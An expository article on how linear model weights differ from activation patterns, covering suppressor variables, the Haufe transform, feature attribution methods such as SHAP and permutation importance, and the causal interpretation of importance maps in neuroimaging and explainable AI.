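# Recovering the activation pattern of a linear model from data, and why estimates can look simpler than the truth

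## What is an activation pattern, and how does it differ from the weight vector?

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each of several measurements by a fixed number and adding up the results. The measurements are its features, the fixed numbers its weights, and the quantity to predict its target. Because the weights are so easy to print out, people tend to read them as a map of where the relevant information sits: a feature with a large weight must have a lot to do with the target, and a feature with a weight near zero must have little. Neither inference is safe. The map that such readers want is usually a different vector, the activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign with which a signal shows up in each feature. (The name has nothing to do with which units of a neural network are on or off.)

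Most of the theory comes from brain imaging, where the features are voltages at electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or blood-flow signals from small blocks of tissue (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). The target might be the hand that a person is about to move. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013). They imagine a surgeon who relies on a classifier's weights and so cuts in the wrong place and misses the right one. Researchers in explainable AI, who build tools to show why a model gave a certain output, have also adopted the distinction between activation patterns and weights.

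Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that the activation pattern is a property of the data, so nobody can ensure that it is simple. Estimates of the pattern, however, can be biased towards looking simple, with only a few features standing out. Such estimates are easier to understand than ones in which every feature stands out.

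### Forward and backward models

Write the features as a list x = (x₁, …, x_M) and the weights as w = (w₁, …, w_M). The model's output is then

ŷ = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M,

where wᵀx is shorthand for the sum and the hat marks an estimate. This is a backward model: it goes from the measured data back to the signal behind them. Brain-imaging researchers also call w an extraction filter, since its purpose is to let the signal through and keep everything else out. A forward model runs in the direction in which the data arose,

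x = a s + noise,

so that each feature xᵢ equals aᵢ times the signal s, plus whatever else that feature picks up. The vector a is the activation pattern. If a₃ = 0, feature 3 has no trace of the signal. If a₃ = −2, feature 3 falls by two units, on average, when the signal rises by one. Machine-learning writers usually call forward models generative and backward models discriminative.

w and a are related through covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive if the quantities tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The feature covariance matrix Σ has Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j.

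### A feature without signal that the model needs

Suppose that one sensor records a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, say the heartbeat, and that a second sensor records the heartbeat alone:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d.

Let the signal s and the heartbeat d be uncorrelated, with Var(s) = 1 and Var(d) = 4. The heartbeat then accounts for four fifths of the variance of x₁, and x₁ alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with the signal. The weights w = (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Someone who read these weights as the signal's strength in each sensor would conclude that it is equally strong in both, with opposite signs, although x₂ contains none of it.

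Now multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. The variances are Var(x₁) = 1 + 4 = 5 and Var(x₂) = 4, and the covariance of the two features is 4, because the heartbeat is all they share. So

Σw = (5·1 + 4·(−1), 4·1 + 4·(−1)) = (1, 0).

The second entry vanishes, and (1, 0) is exactly the vector by which s enters the features.

A feature like x₂, which is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in other features, is a suppressor variable. Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, credit P. Horst with identifying and naming such variables in 1941. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe an ordinary case in which the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure shifts with age, a good model corrects for age by giving it a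 nonzero weight. A doctor looking at that weight could easily mistake age for a risk factor.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows geometrically how far the weights can differ from the pattern when the data consist of one signal and one disturbance. To remove the disturbance completely, w must be perpendicular to the disturbance's pattern, which is (1, 1) in the heartbeat example. With two features, this requirement fixes the direction of w, so that direction depends only on the disturbance, apart from its sign. If the second sensor picked up the heartbeat at half strength, the disturbance's pattern would be (1, ½) and the best weights would be (1, −2), even though the signal's pattern stayed the same. Changing the signal's pattern would change only the length and sign of w.

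A zero weight also does not show that a feature lacks the signal. Let x₁ = s and x₂ = s + e, where e is independent noise. The best weights are (1, 0), because x₁ already equals s and using x₂ would only add noise. But the pattern is (1, 1), because both features contain the signal at full strength. According to Haufe and colleagues, nonzero weights on both sensors in the heartbeat example show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

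### Why a useless feature can get twice the weight

The heartbeat example might suggest that suppressors give themselves away by a negative weight, or at least by a weight no larger than that of the informative feature. A second example from Haufe and colleagues rules this out. Two classes of data, which could be trials of left-hand and right-hand movement, follow bell-shaped distributions around the means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class the features have the covariance matrix

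Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The classes differ by 3 in x₁ and not at all in x₂.

For data like these, linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for telling two classes apart, is the best possible classifier. Its weights solve the equation Σw = (difference of the class means), which here means

1.02 w₁ − 0.30 w₂ = 3,
−0.30 w₁ + 0.15 w₂ = 0.

The second line alone forces w₂ = 2w₁. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, 2): the feature with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the feature that has all of it, and with the same sign. The pattern needs no further work, since Σw is the difference of the means by construction, and that is proportional to (1, 0). (Using the covariance of the pooled data instead of the covariance within classes changes the length of this vector and leaves its direction alone.)

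The factor of two comes from the relationship between the noise in x₁ and the noise in x₂. Within a class, both variables vary only because of noise. The best linear estimate of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is −2x₂, because Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₂) = −0.30/0.15 = −2. Subtracting that estimate from x₁ gives x₁ + 2x₂. The noise variance drops from 1.02 to 0.42 while the distance between the class means stays at 3, so the share of misclassified cases falls from about 7% to about 1%. The weight is as large as 2 because x₂ fluctuates less than x₁ and must be scaled up to cancel noise in x₁. In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew, the class label correlated at 0.83 with x₁, 0.04 with x₂ and 0.92 with the weighted sum.

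The conclusion doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) solves the same two-class problem for noise with any standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and any correlation r. The optimal weights are in the ratio 1 to −rσ₁/σ₂, so the suppressor's weight can have either sign, and its relative size grows without limit as σ₂ shrinks. The pattern's entry for the suppressor is zero in every case.

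### The transformation from weights to pattern

Both examples used the same step, multiplication by Σ. For a model with one output the full formula is

a = Σw / Var(ŷ).

Entry i of Σw is the sum of Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)·wⱼ over all features j, which equals Cov(xᵢ, ŷ), the covariance of feature i with the model's output. Dividing by the variance of the output gives a regression slope, the average change in feature i when the output rises by one unit. The backward model predicts the signal from the features, and the formula then predicts each feature from that estimate of the signal. In the heartbeat example, x₂ rises with the part of the output that comes from x₁ and falls by the same amount with the part that comes from x₂ itself, so its covariance with the output is zero.

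A model may extract several signals at once. Its weight vectors then form the columns of a matrix W, its outputs form a vector ŝ with covariance matrix Σ_ŝ, and the patterns are the columns of

A = Σ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹.

The inverse at the end replaces the division by Var(ŷ) and also accounts for correlations between outputs. Suppose the two sensors feed two outputs, x₁ − x₂ for the brain signal and x₂ for the heartbeat. The formula returns the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which means the brain signal reaches only the first sensor while the heartbeat reaches both. Haufe and colleagues prove that each linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the outputs.

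The weights can be read directly, without the transformation, when they are proportional to the pattern. This is true for every w if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Uncorrelated features make Σ diagonal, so the formula multiplies each weight by the variance of its own feature, and equal variances make that factor the same for every weight. Haufe and colleagues mention only the lack of correlation, but equal variances are necessary too. Proportionality can also arise for one particular w, when Σ scales that vector without changing its direction. *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005) contains an example in which two neighbouring electrodes record the same signal, each with its own independent noise of equal strength. The weights (1, 1) average some of the noise away, and the pattern is also (1, 1).

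Features in real measurements are usually correlated, and rescaling them to equal variance doesn't remove the correlations. Electrical activity in the brain spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes at once, so EEG channels share both signals and disturbances. Haufe and colleagues found similar overlap in fMRI. They also extracted five rhythmic components from a five-minute EEG recording of a person resting with eyes closed. All five weight vectors peaked over the middle of the head, although three of the components came from visual areas at the back.

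### Where the idea came from

Researchers were computing patterns from trained classifiers about a decade before the paper that made the practice standard. Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography*, trained linear classifiers on short stretches of brain recordings, for example to predict whether a person was about to press a button with the left or the right hand. They then computed what they called a sensor projection, a = Xy/(yᵀy), where X holds the sensor readings and y the classifier's outputs over time. This is the one-signal formula, with sums over samples in place of the covariance and the variance. For one subject, they fitted a single current source to the resulting map, and it lay in the part of the sensory-motor cortex that corresponds to the left hand. They also warned that the projection includes any other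 activity that happens to correlate with the output, a caution that still applies to such maps.

*Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG*, by Parra and three co-authors, placed the method within a general linear model of how brain sources mix at the scalp. It also contains an early form of the subtraction example, with weights (1, −1) and a second electrode that records only the interfering source. Haufe and colleagues credit this work and note that the 2005 least-squares fit gives the same solution as their own formula. They added the theorem for any linear backward model, the systematic contrast between patterns and filters, and the argument that many published interpretations of classifier weights were unsound.

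Kindermans and colleagues later derived the formula's one-signal form differently, by requiring that the data left after removing the estimated signal have no covariance with the output, and applied it neuron by neuron in deep networks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply it to linear approximations of a nonlinear model around a single input. The formula is now routine in EEG research. For example, *Functional Connectivity-Guided Band Selection for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) calls it the Haufe transform and obtains it from a standard function of the software package MNE-Python.

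### Three vectors under one name

In this literature, "the pattern" can mean any of three vectors, depending on whether it is defined using the real signal s, the recorded target y, or the model's output ŷ.

| Name | Definition | What one needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal pattern | a in x = a s + noise | The true forward model, known only in simulations |
| Target covariance | c = Cov(x, y) | Features and recorded targets, but no model |
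| Output pattern | Σw / Var(ŷ) | Features and a fitted model, but no targets |

In the heartbeat example, with the signal as the recorded target, the signal pattern, the target covariance and the output pattern are all (1, 0). In the two-class example, with the classes coded as +1 and −1 and the weights set to (1, 2), the signal pattern and the target covariance are both (1.5, 0), while the output pattern is (1, 0). The difference in length means little because it depends on the units chosen for the signal and the output, so researchers usually compare only the directions of maps. They disagree about which of the three best explains a model, as opposed to the data behind it.

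## Which importance map counts as the true one?

An importance map assigns a number to each feature. Researchers judge an estimated map by comparing it with a ground-truth map, and at least four maps could serve as the ground truth. They differ even in the heartbeat example (x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d), where the target is the brain signal s.

The weights, (1, −1), describe what the model computes. If x₂ rises by one unit while x₁ stays fixed, the output falls by one unit. The pattern, (1, 0), describes where the signal is. Some researchers instead measure how much a feature adds once all the others are available. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measurements, calls this the feature's incremental predictive value. One way to measure it is to refit the model without the feature and see how much the error rises. Without x₁ the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, and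 without x₂ it rises from 0 to 0.8, so this map is (1, 0.8). A fourth map shows how the target would change if somebody changed each feature. Changing a sensor's reading does nothing to the brain, so the map of causal effects is (0, 0).

None of these maps contains an estimation error, so more data would not bring them together. They answer different questions.

A feature's association with the target given all other features is closely tied to its weight. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) and related work measure this association by leaving out one feature at a time, and the guide notes that the result is nonzero only for features that have it. For squared error, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives a formula that, in a linear model, reduces to wⱼ² times the part of xⱼ's variance that the other features cannot predict. This map therefore picks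 out the same features as the best model's nonzero weights, unless the other features predict xⱼ perfectly. If two features are exact copies of each other, both get zero whatever their coefficients, because either can replace the other. That result suits someone who wants to drop one redundant measurement, but not someone looking for the signal, who would find nothing at either place. Dropping both copies could leave the model with no predictive power.

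### The case for the weights

Many people who build explanation methods start from axioms, and for a linear model the usual axioms lead to the weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, work through three of them. Completeness requires the features' contributions to add up to the difference between the output for the given input and the output for a baseline input. Sensitivity requires a contribution of zero for any feature that never changes the output. Linearity requires the contributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the contributions for each model.

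Now split the model wᵀx into one-feature models wⱼxⱼ. In each piece, sensitivity gives every other feature zero, and completeness then gives feature j the whole change. Linearity adds the pieces back together, which leaves only one possible map,

wⱼ(xⱼ − baseline value of xⱼ).

The activation pattern violates sensitivity because it can assign importance to an input the model ignores. When x₁ = s and x₂ = s + e, the best model ignores x₂, yet the pattern is (1, 1).

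Taimeskhanov and Garreau find completeness and sensitivity too restrictive, and keep only linearity for their own framework. The axioms also don't account for how the features vary together, so they give the same map whether x₂ carries its own evidence about the target or only cancels noise in x₁. Most readers of an importance map want to know which of these x₂ does.

### The case for association with the target

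In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues start from what people take an importance map to mean. Someone who learns that a brain region is "important" for predicting a disease will treat the region as a correlate of the disease, or even as a cause. They therefore propose a minimum requirement:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent.

A feature must be associated with the target to be important, but a model may ignore some associated features. In the linear data they study, dependence means a nonzero covariance, so only features with a nonzero entry in the target covariance c can count as important. In their simulations, the signal is the class label itself, so the same features have the nonzero entries in the signal pattern a. With this definition, researchers can build data for which they know the right answer and score explanation methods against it.

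Haufe and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the requirement holds for all the purposes people usually want explanations for, including checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions. The argument is convincing for discovery, since a biologist who follows up a suppressor will find no relation to the disease. But it goes too far for work on the model itself. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to know every feature a model uses in order to prune the rest, and that developer has to keep the suppressors.

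The requirement also does not determine how large an importance score should be. In 2023, Wilming and colleagues considered a suppressor that contains a trace of the signal, which is likely in practice, and conceded that its correct score is unclear. The signal pattern provides a value, but treating that value as correct assumes that importance should measure the strength of the signal in each feature.

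### Which methods give importance to a suppressor

The same 2023 paper derives formulas for what popular explanation methods return on its two-class problem, where the class label is +1 or −1. As before, σ₁, σ₂ and r are the standard deviations and the correlation of the noise. The table gives the formulas and, in the last column, their values for r = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8 and σ₂² = 0.5. Scaling the weights to length one gives α = 1/√(1 + r²σ₁²/σ₂²).

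| Method | Informative feature x₁ | Suppressor x₂ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | α | −αrσ₁/σ₂ | 0.70, −0.71 |
| Pattern, Σw | α(1 + σ₁²(1 − r²)) | 0 | 0.91, 0 |
| Pixel flipping | 2α − α² + α²σ₁²(2r² − 1) | α²r²σ₁² | 1.02, 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 2α + 2α²r²σ₁² | 2α²r²σ₁² | 1.91, 0.51 |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | αx₁ | −αrσ₁x₂/σ₂ | 0.70x₁, −0.71x₂ |

(For the pattern of x₁ the paper has ασ₁²(1 − r²), because it multiplies the weights by the covariance of the noise alone. The table uses the covariance of the features.)

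In its simplest form, pixel flipping sets a feature's weight to zero and records the rise in squared error. Permutation importance instead shuffles the feature's values among the cases. For the suppressor, the rise in error is then exactly twice as large, because a shuffled x₂ no longer cancels noise in x₁ and also adds noise of its own. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in expected output that each one brings, which is called the Shapley value. Accounting for correlations between features when computing the expected output doesn't bring the suppressor's score to zero, and it makes that score depend on the value of x₁.

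LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, also gives x₂ importance, as do partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations. The methods that return zero include the pattern and two that track how the average output varies with the value of one feature at a time. They return zero because x₂ on its own has no relation to the output, and only a method that considers it together with x₁ can give it importance.

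These formulas establish what the methods measure, but not whether the methods are wrong. Deleting x₂ does raise the error by 0.25, which anyone who maintains the model would want to know. But researchers often use pixel flipping to validate other maps. A map that highlights the suppressor will pass, and the researchers may mistake this for evidence that the suppressor is related to the target.

### An objection: the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions

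The pattern is a poor guide to how the model works. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, show this by rewriting the output pattern in the form that Parra and colleagues had used, Xŷ / (ŷᵀŷ), where X holds the centred features and ŷ the model's outputs. The weights do not appear in this formula, so two models with the same outputs on the same data have the same pattern, however differently they work. Suppose that two sensors both record s without noise. A model with weights (1, 0) ignores the second sensor and one with weights (0, 1) ignores the first, but both have the pattern (1, 1). The problem is worse in brain imaging, where datasets usually have far more voxels (the small blocks of tissue that serve as features) than subjects, so many different weight vectors produce identical outputs on the training data.

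Two models with highly correlated outputs also have similar correlations between each feature and the output. If the outputs correlate at ρ, a feature's correlation with one differs from its correlation with the other by at most √(2(1 − ρ)), which is about 0.14 for ρ = 0.99.

Mauri and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans of 2,600 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used a linear method, RVoxM, to train two models to predict age. They forced one model's weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities deep in the brain, and the other's to zero outside one hemisphere. Both models still predicted well, with a mean absolute error within 6% of the unrestricted model's. Their output patterns looked very similar to each other, and similar to the map that comes from regressing each voxel on the subjects' real ages. You cannot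 tell from the one-hemisphere model's pattern that the model ignores half of the brain.

The algebra holds for every linear model, so the experiment only has to show that the problem arises with real data and reasonable accuracy. Comparing two models by eye is enough for that, though it would be weak evidence for a general claim about brain scans. The objection is therefore right that an output pattern cannot show which features a model uses.

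Mauri and colleagues use a forward model in their own method. It first uses the real ages to estimate how age changes each voxel, then computes the predictive weights from that estimate. They recommend the forward map for interpretation, but they reject using a transformed weight vector to explain how an existing predictor works.

### Explaining the data and explaining the model

One reply is that the pattern is meant to show which voxels change with age, not how the model computes its output. The voxels outside the box do change with age, so the map correctly includes them. Wilming and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2021 that a model may use only some of the features related to its target, and that a map of what influences the output is useful for debugging.

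Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make the same distinction for Shapley values. One version treats the features as if they could be changed independently, and for a linear model it gives wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). The other accounts for their correlations. In a test with loan data, Chen and colleagues replaced an applicant's features with their averages, starting with the most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features using the first version. This was almost guaranteed, because replacing xⱼ with its mean changes a linear score by exactly the amount that version assigns to the feature. Still, the first version is the right one for an applicant who wants to know what raised or lowered the bank's score.

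The second test used real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The Shapley values that account for correlations between genes identified more of the 40 than those based only on the model's weights. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so an importance map that followed its weights missed genes that contributed to the response. Using a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped. The result supports explaining the data rather than the model when the aim is discovery, but it doesn't show that one kind of Shapley value is generally better at finding causes.

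A third example resembles Mauri and colleagues' objection. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The correlation-based method still assigned importance to body mass index. This is false as a description of what the model computes, but it is a useful warning for an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs an excluded feature from its proxies. The aims of being true to the model and being true to the data still conflict in recent work. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) proposes a method that never queries the model, so it can only aim to be true to the data.

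The reply suffices for questions about the data, but it also makes the model seem unnecessary. If all that matters is which features relate to age, one can compute their covariance with the recorded ages without training a predictor, although using a model might still give a more accurate estimate. The output pattern answers a narrower question, namely which features rise and fall with this model's output. If a model has learned to follow a scanner artefact instead of the disease, its output will covary with the artefact, and the output pattern can expose that. It can't show whether the model detects the artefact from the highlighted voxels or from others.

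Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map by keeping only the features that appear in both. For the one-hemisphere model, this would give a sensible result: the age-related voxels in the hemisphere that the model uses. In the heartbeat example, it would keep x₁ and drop x₂, even though the model depends on x₂. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the output becomes s + d and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 4.

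Keeping both maps and looking at where they disagree is more informative than choosing one. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may be using a relation between sex and job performance in its training data, or it may be using the attribute to remove differences between the sexes from other features, so that its output no longer varies with sex. The weight is nonzero in both cases. The covariance between the attribute and the output helps to tell them apart, because it is zero if the model has removed those differences completely. A zero weight with a nonzero covariance means that the output still varies with the attribute through other features.

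The same ambiguity arises with watermarks on images. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model may use a watermark only to suppress unwanted variation, not as a shortcut for predicting the answer. Such a model does not necessarily get worse on images without watermarks, just as the heartbeat model still outputs s if the heartbeat vanishes from both sensors at once. A shortcut fails when its cue disappears. Attribution scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so one has to check whether the watermark is related to the target in the training data.

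### When the pattern has a causal meaning

An association between a feature and the target does not show how changing one would affect the other. Mauri and colleagues interpret their forward map causally, as the average change in each voxel if one could set a person's age at will. They say this requires that the target cause the features, as ageing changes the brain, and that the model include any common causes of both. An unobserved common cause would add its own effect to the map.

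Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what follows when these conditions hold and when they don't. They distinguish experiments in which the researcher sets a stimulus and then records the brain, so the target causes the features, from experiments in which brain activity precedes a response such as a movement, so the features may cause the target. They ask two questions about each feature. The first, which concerns the pattern, is whether the feature considered alone depends on the experimental condition. The second, which concerns the weights, is whether it still does given all the other features.

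| Depends on the condition | Depends on it given all other features | If the condition is a randomised stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |
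| No | No | Not an effect | Not a cause |

"Direct" and "indirect" are relative to the features the researchers measured. In either kind of experiment, the second column alone doesn't support a causal conclusion. A suppressor depends on the stimulus given the other features, even though it isn't an effect of the stimulus. A real effect can be independent of the stimulus given the other features if one of them carries all of its information about the stimulus. When the researcher randomises the stimulus, the first column alone is enough to identify an effect, because nothing else can explain the association. When the features are related to a response instead, an association could also come from a common cause.

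We can learn more from the two columns together than from either alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded EEG from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in several higher brain areas, including the precuneus, changed with the instruction but gave no further information about it once the other features were known. They concluded that these areas respond to the instruction only indirectly, through other cortical processes.

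All of these rules assume faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel so precisely that an association disappears. In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues consider such cancellation irrelevant in practice. Control systems, however, produce it on purpose. Let x₂ be the outdoor temperature and x₁ the contribution of a heater that compensates for it, and measure everything as a deviation from the average:

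x₁ = −x₂ + e,  y = x₁ + x₂,

where y is the indoor temperature and e is the heater's random error. Substituting gives y = e, so the outdoor temperature has no association with the indoor temperature. The best weights are (1, 1) and the pattern is (1, 0). By the association requirement, x₂ is unimportant. Yet it has a direct effect on y, and anyone who holds the heater fixed will see it.

Haufe and colleagues use data with the same distribution to illustrate the opposite causal story. In their example, y and x₂ are independent and both influence a measurement x₁ = y − x₂, so x₂ is an ordinary suppressor with no effect on y. Because the distributions are identical, no weight vector, pattern or conditional association can distinguish the two stories. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

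### Collider bias

The suppressor's usefulness in the second story comes from collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and learning its value makes those causes informative about each other. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The blood glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. Breakfast has nothing to do with diabetes in this model. But a reading of 120 means diabetes with a probability of about 99% if the patient ate nothing, and of less than 1% if the patient ate an average breakfast (C = 60). Given the reading, carbohydrates seem to protect against diabetes, and the ordinary Shapley value for C accordingly comes out negative.

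Looking at each feature separately avoids this error, which is a good argument for the pattern. Martin and Haufe think this is not enough, because some features are informative only in combination. If x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and y = x₁x₂, neither is associated with y, but together they determine it. A linear model could not use this relation, but for nonlinear models the example contradicts the rule that every important feature must be associated with y on its own.

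Their remedy is to evaluate each feature in a context that one imposes instead of merely observing. The score for feature xⱼ in the context of other features S becomes

E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)],

where E is the expected value and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Averaging over all contexts gives the cc-Shapley value. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer reflects breakfast or diabetes, so C contributes nothing and gets zero. The glucose reading keeps its importance, and the benefit of correcting for breakfast now counts towards it.

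The method also distinguishes between the two causal structures that produce identical data. When x₁ is a measurement that y and x₂ both influence, x₂ gets zero. When x₂ is the outdoor temperature, it gets x₂/2, because the context now includes the case in which someone holds the heater at a fixed setting. More generally, Martin and Haufe show that if the features cause the target and no hidden common cause interferes, a prediction from xⱼ and a given context is the same whether the context is imposed or observed.

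A cc-Shapley value is still not a causal effect. Glucose gets a high score although raising a patient's glucose for an afternoon would not cause diabetes. An earlier variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature itself as well as on the context, and gives every feature zero when the target causes the features. Those zeros correctly describe the features' effects on the target, but they don't help show where a signal appears. The larger problem is that cc-Shapley needs a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It also needs a separate fit for each context, and the number of contexts doubles with every added feature. Neither requirement is realistic at present for thousands of voxels.

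No single map deserves to be called the true one for every purpose. The choice follows from the question:

| Question | Map to use | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| What would change the model's output? | Weights | Their size depends on the features' units |
| Where does the signal appear in the data? | Signal pattern; in practice, an estimate such as the target covariance | The recorded target may not equal the signal |
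| What rises and falls with the model's output? | Output pattern | Does not show which features the model uses |
| Which single feature could one drop without losing accuracy? | Association given all other features | Gives zero to both of two identical features |
| Does the model exploit a sensitive feature or correct for it? | Weights and output pattern together | Zero covariance rules out only a linear relation |
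| Which features does a stimulus affect? | Pattern | Requires a randomised stimulus |
| What would change the target itself? | Causal effects | Requires an experiment or a known causal graph |

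## When do the data determine the pattern?

The signal pattern a shows where a signal appears in the data. We can't observe it directly, so we have to infer it from a fitted model, from recorded features and targets, or from both. Even with unlimited data, when we know the feature covariance matrix Σ and the target covariance c exactly, a can be impossible to determine. We write p for the output pattern Σw/Var(ŷ) to distinguish it from a.

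### Weights without data

Suppose a paper prints a weight map and gives no access to the data. Take any vector q for which qᵀw, the sum of the products qᵢwᵢ, is positive. Some valid covariance matrix Σ then satisfies Σw = q, so the output pattern could point in the direction of q. ("Valid" means that Σ is symmetric and gives every weighted sum of the features a positive variance.)

The condition is necessary because qᵀw = wᵀΣw, which is the variance of the model's output. It is also sufficient, since one can write down a suitable matrix:

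Σ = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw) + qqᵀ/(qᵀw),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by w makes the first two terms cancel and leaves q. To check that Σ is valid, take any nonzero weight vector v and compute vᵀΣv. The first two terms contribute the squared length of the part of v that is perpendicular to w, and the third contributes (qᵀv)²/(qᵀw). Neither is negative, and they cannot both be zero: if v has no part perpendicular to w, it is a multiple of w, and then qᵀv is not zero. Numerical optimisers rely on the same fact when they need a curvature matrix that turns a given step into a given change of gradient. Berglund, Zhang and Johansson (2024), in *Soft quasi-Newton*, state the condition in that setting.

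With w = (1, −1), for example, two covariance matrices give

[1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] · w = (1, 0),
[0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5] · w = (0, −1).

In the first dataset only feature 1 covaries with the output, in the second only feature 2, and the printed weights are identical.

The weights alone establish only that pᵀw > 0, so at least one feature has a weight and a pattern entry of the same sign. For a map of 10,000 voxels, this is one inequality in 10,000 unknowns. Standardising the features to unit variance narrows the possibilities but does not determine even the signs of the pattern entries. If the weights are (1, −0.5) and the two standardised features have correlation r, then Σw = (1 − 0.5r, r − 0.5). The second entry is negative if r < 0.5, zero if r = 0.5 and positive if r > 0.5.

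Σ doesn't involve the target, so such a paper can easily include it (or the pattern itself) without releasing any labels. A reader with unlabelled recordings from the same population can also estimate Σ. Recordings from a different population will give the output's pattern in that population, which may differ.

The weights suffice in one case, when a method extracts as many linearly independent outputs as there are features. Σ then drops out of the general formula A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, leaving A = (Wᵀ)⁻¹. In the heartbeat example, the weight vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) for the two outputs give the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) by matrix inversion alone. With fewer outputs than features, W has no inverse, and Haufe and colleagues warn that the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, does not return the patterns. For a single output it returns w/(wᵀw), which is the weight vector rescaled.

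Kindermans and colleagues reached the same conclusion by asking which part of an input a linear model responds to. For any vector u with wᵀu ≠ 0, the model outputs exactly ŷ when given uŷ/(wᵀu), so any such u could define the "signal". A unique answer therefore requires an assumption about the rest of the input.

### One output pattern for each model

Any model output can enter a forward model of its own,

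x = p ŷ + u,

where u is the remainder. Haufe and colleagues require the remainder to be uncorrelated with the output. Without this requirement any p would do, because u could absorb the difference. With it, exactly one p is possible. For a single output, their proof goes as follows.

1. Multiply both sides by wᵀ, which gives ŷ = (wᵀp)ŷ + wᵀu. Take the covariance of both sides with ŷ. The remainder drops out, so Var(ŷ) = (wᵀp)Var(ŷ), and therefore wᵀp = 1.
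2. Put this back into the first equation. It now reads ŷ = ŷ + wᵀu, so wᵀu = 0. The weights cancel the remainder completely.
3. Since ŷ and u are uncorrelated, Σ = ppᵀVar(ŷ) + Σ_u, where Σ_u is the covariance matrix of the remainder. Multiply by w. The first term becomes p Var(ŷ) by step 1, and the second vanishes by step 2. What remains is Σw = p Var(ŷ), which is the formula.

This shows that no other p can work. The p given by the formula does work, because the covariance of the remainder with the output is then Σw − p Var(ŷ) = 0. The same argument holds for several outputs, using matrices, provided that no output is a linear combination of the others.

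(The derivation by Kindermans and colleagues is shorter, but this one is worth the trouble for its second step.)

Step 2 holds for every model, including a bad one. Any noise that gets through the linear model becomes part of its output ŷ. In the forward model built from ŷ, the remainder never reaches the output, so the linear model appears to have removed all noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore stress that a unique pattern is not necessarily correct, because the formula describes whatever the model extracted.

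In the heartbeat data (x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, with variances 1 and 4 for the brain signal s and the heartbeat d), a model's output pattern can be unique and still differ from the brain signal's pattern. A model with weights (1, 0) outputs s + d. Its unique output pattern is (5, 4)/5 = (1, 0.8), which has a large entry for a sensor that contains no brain signal. The weights (0, 1) give (1, 1), which is the correct pattern for the heartbeat.

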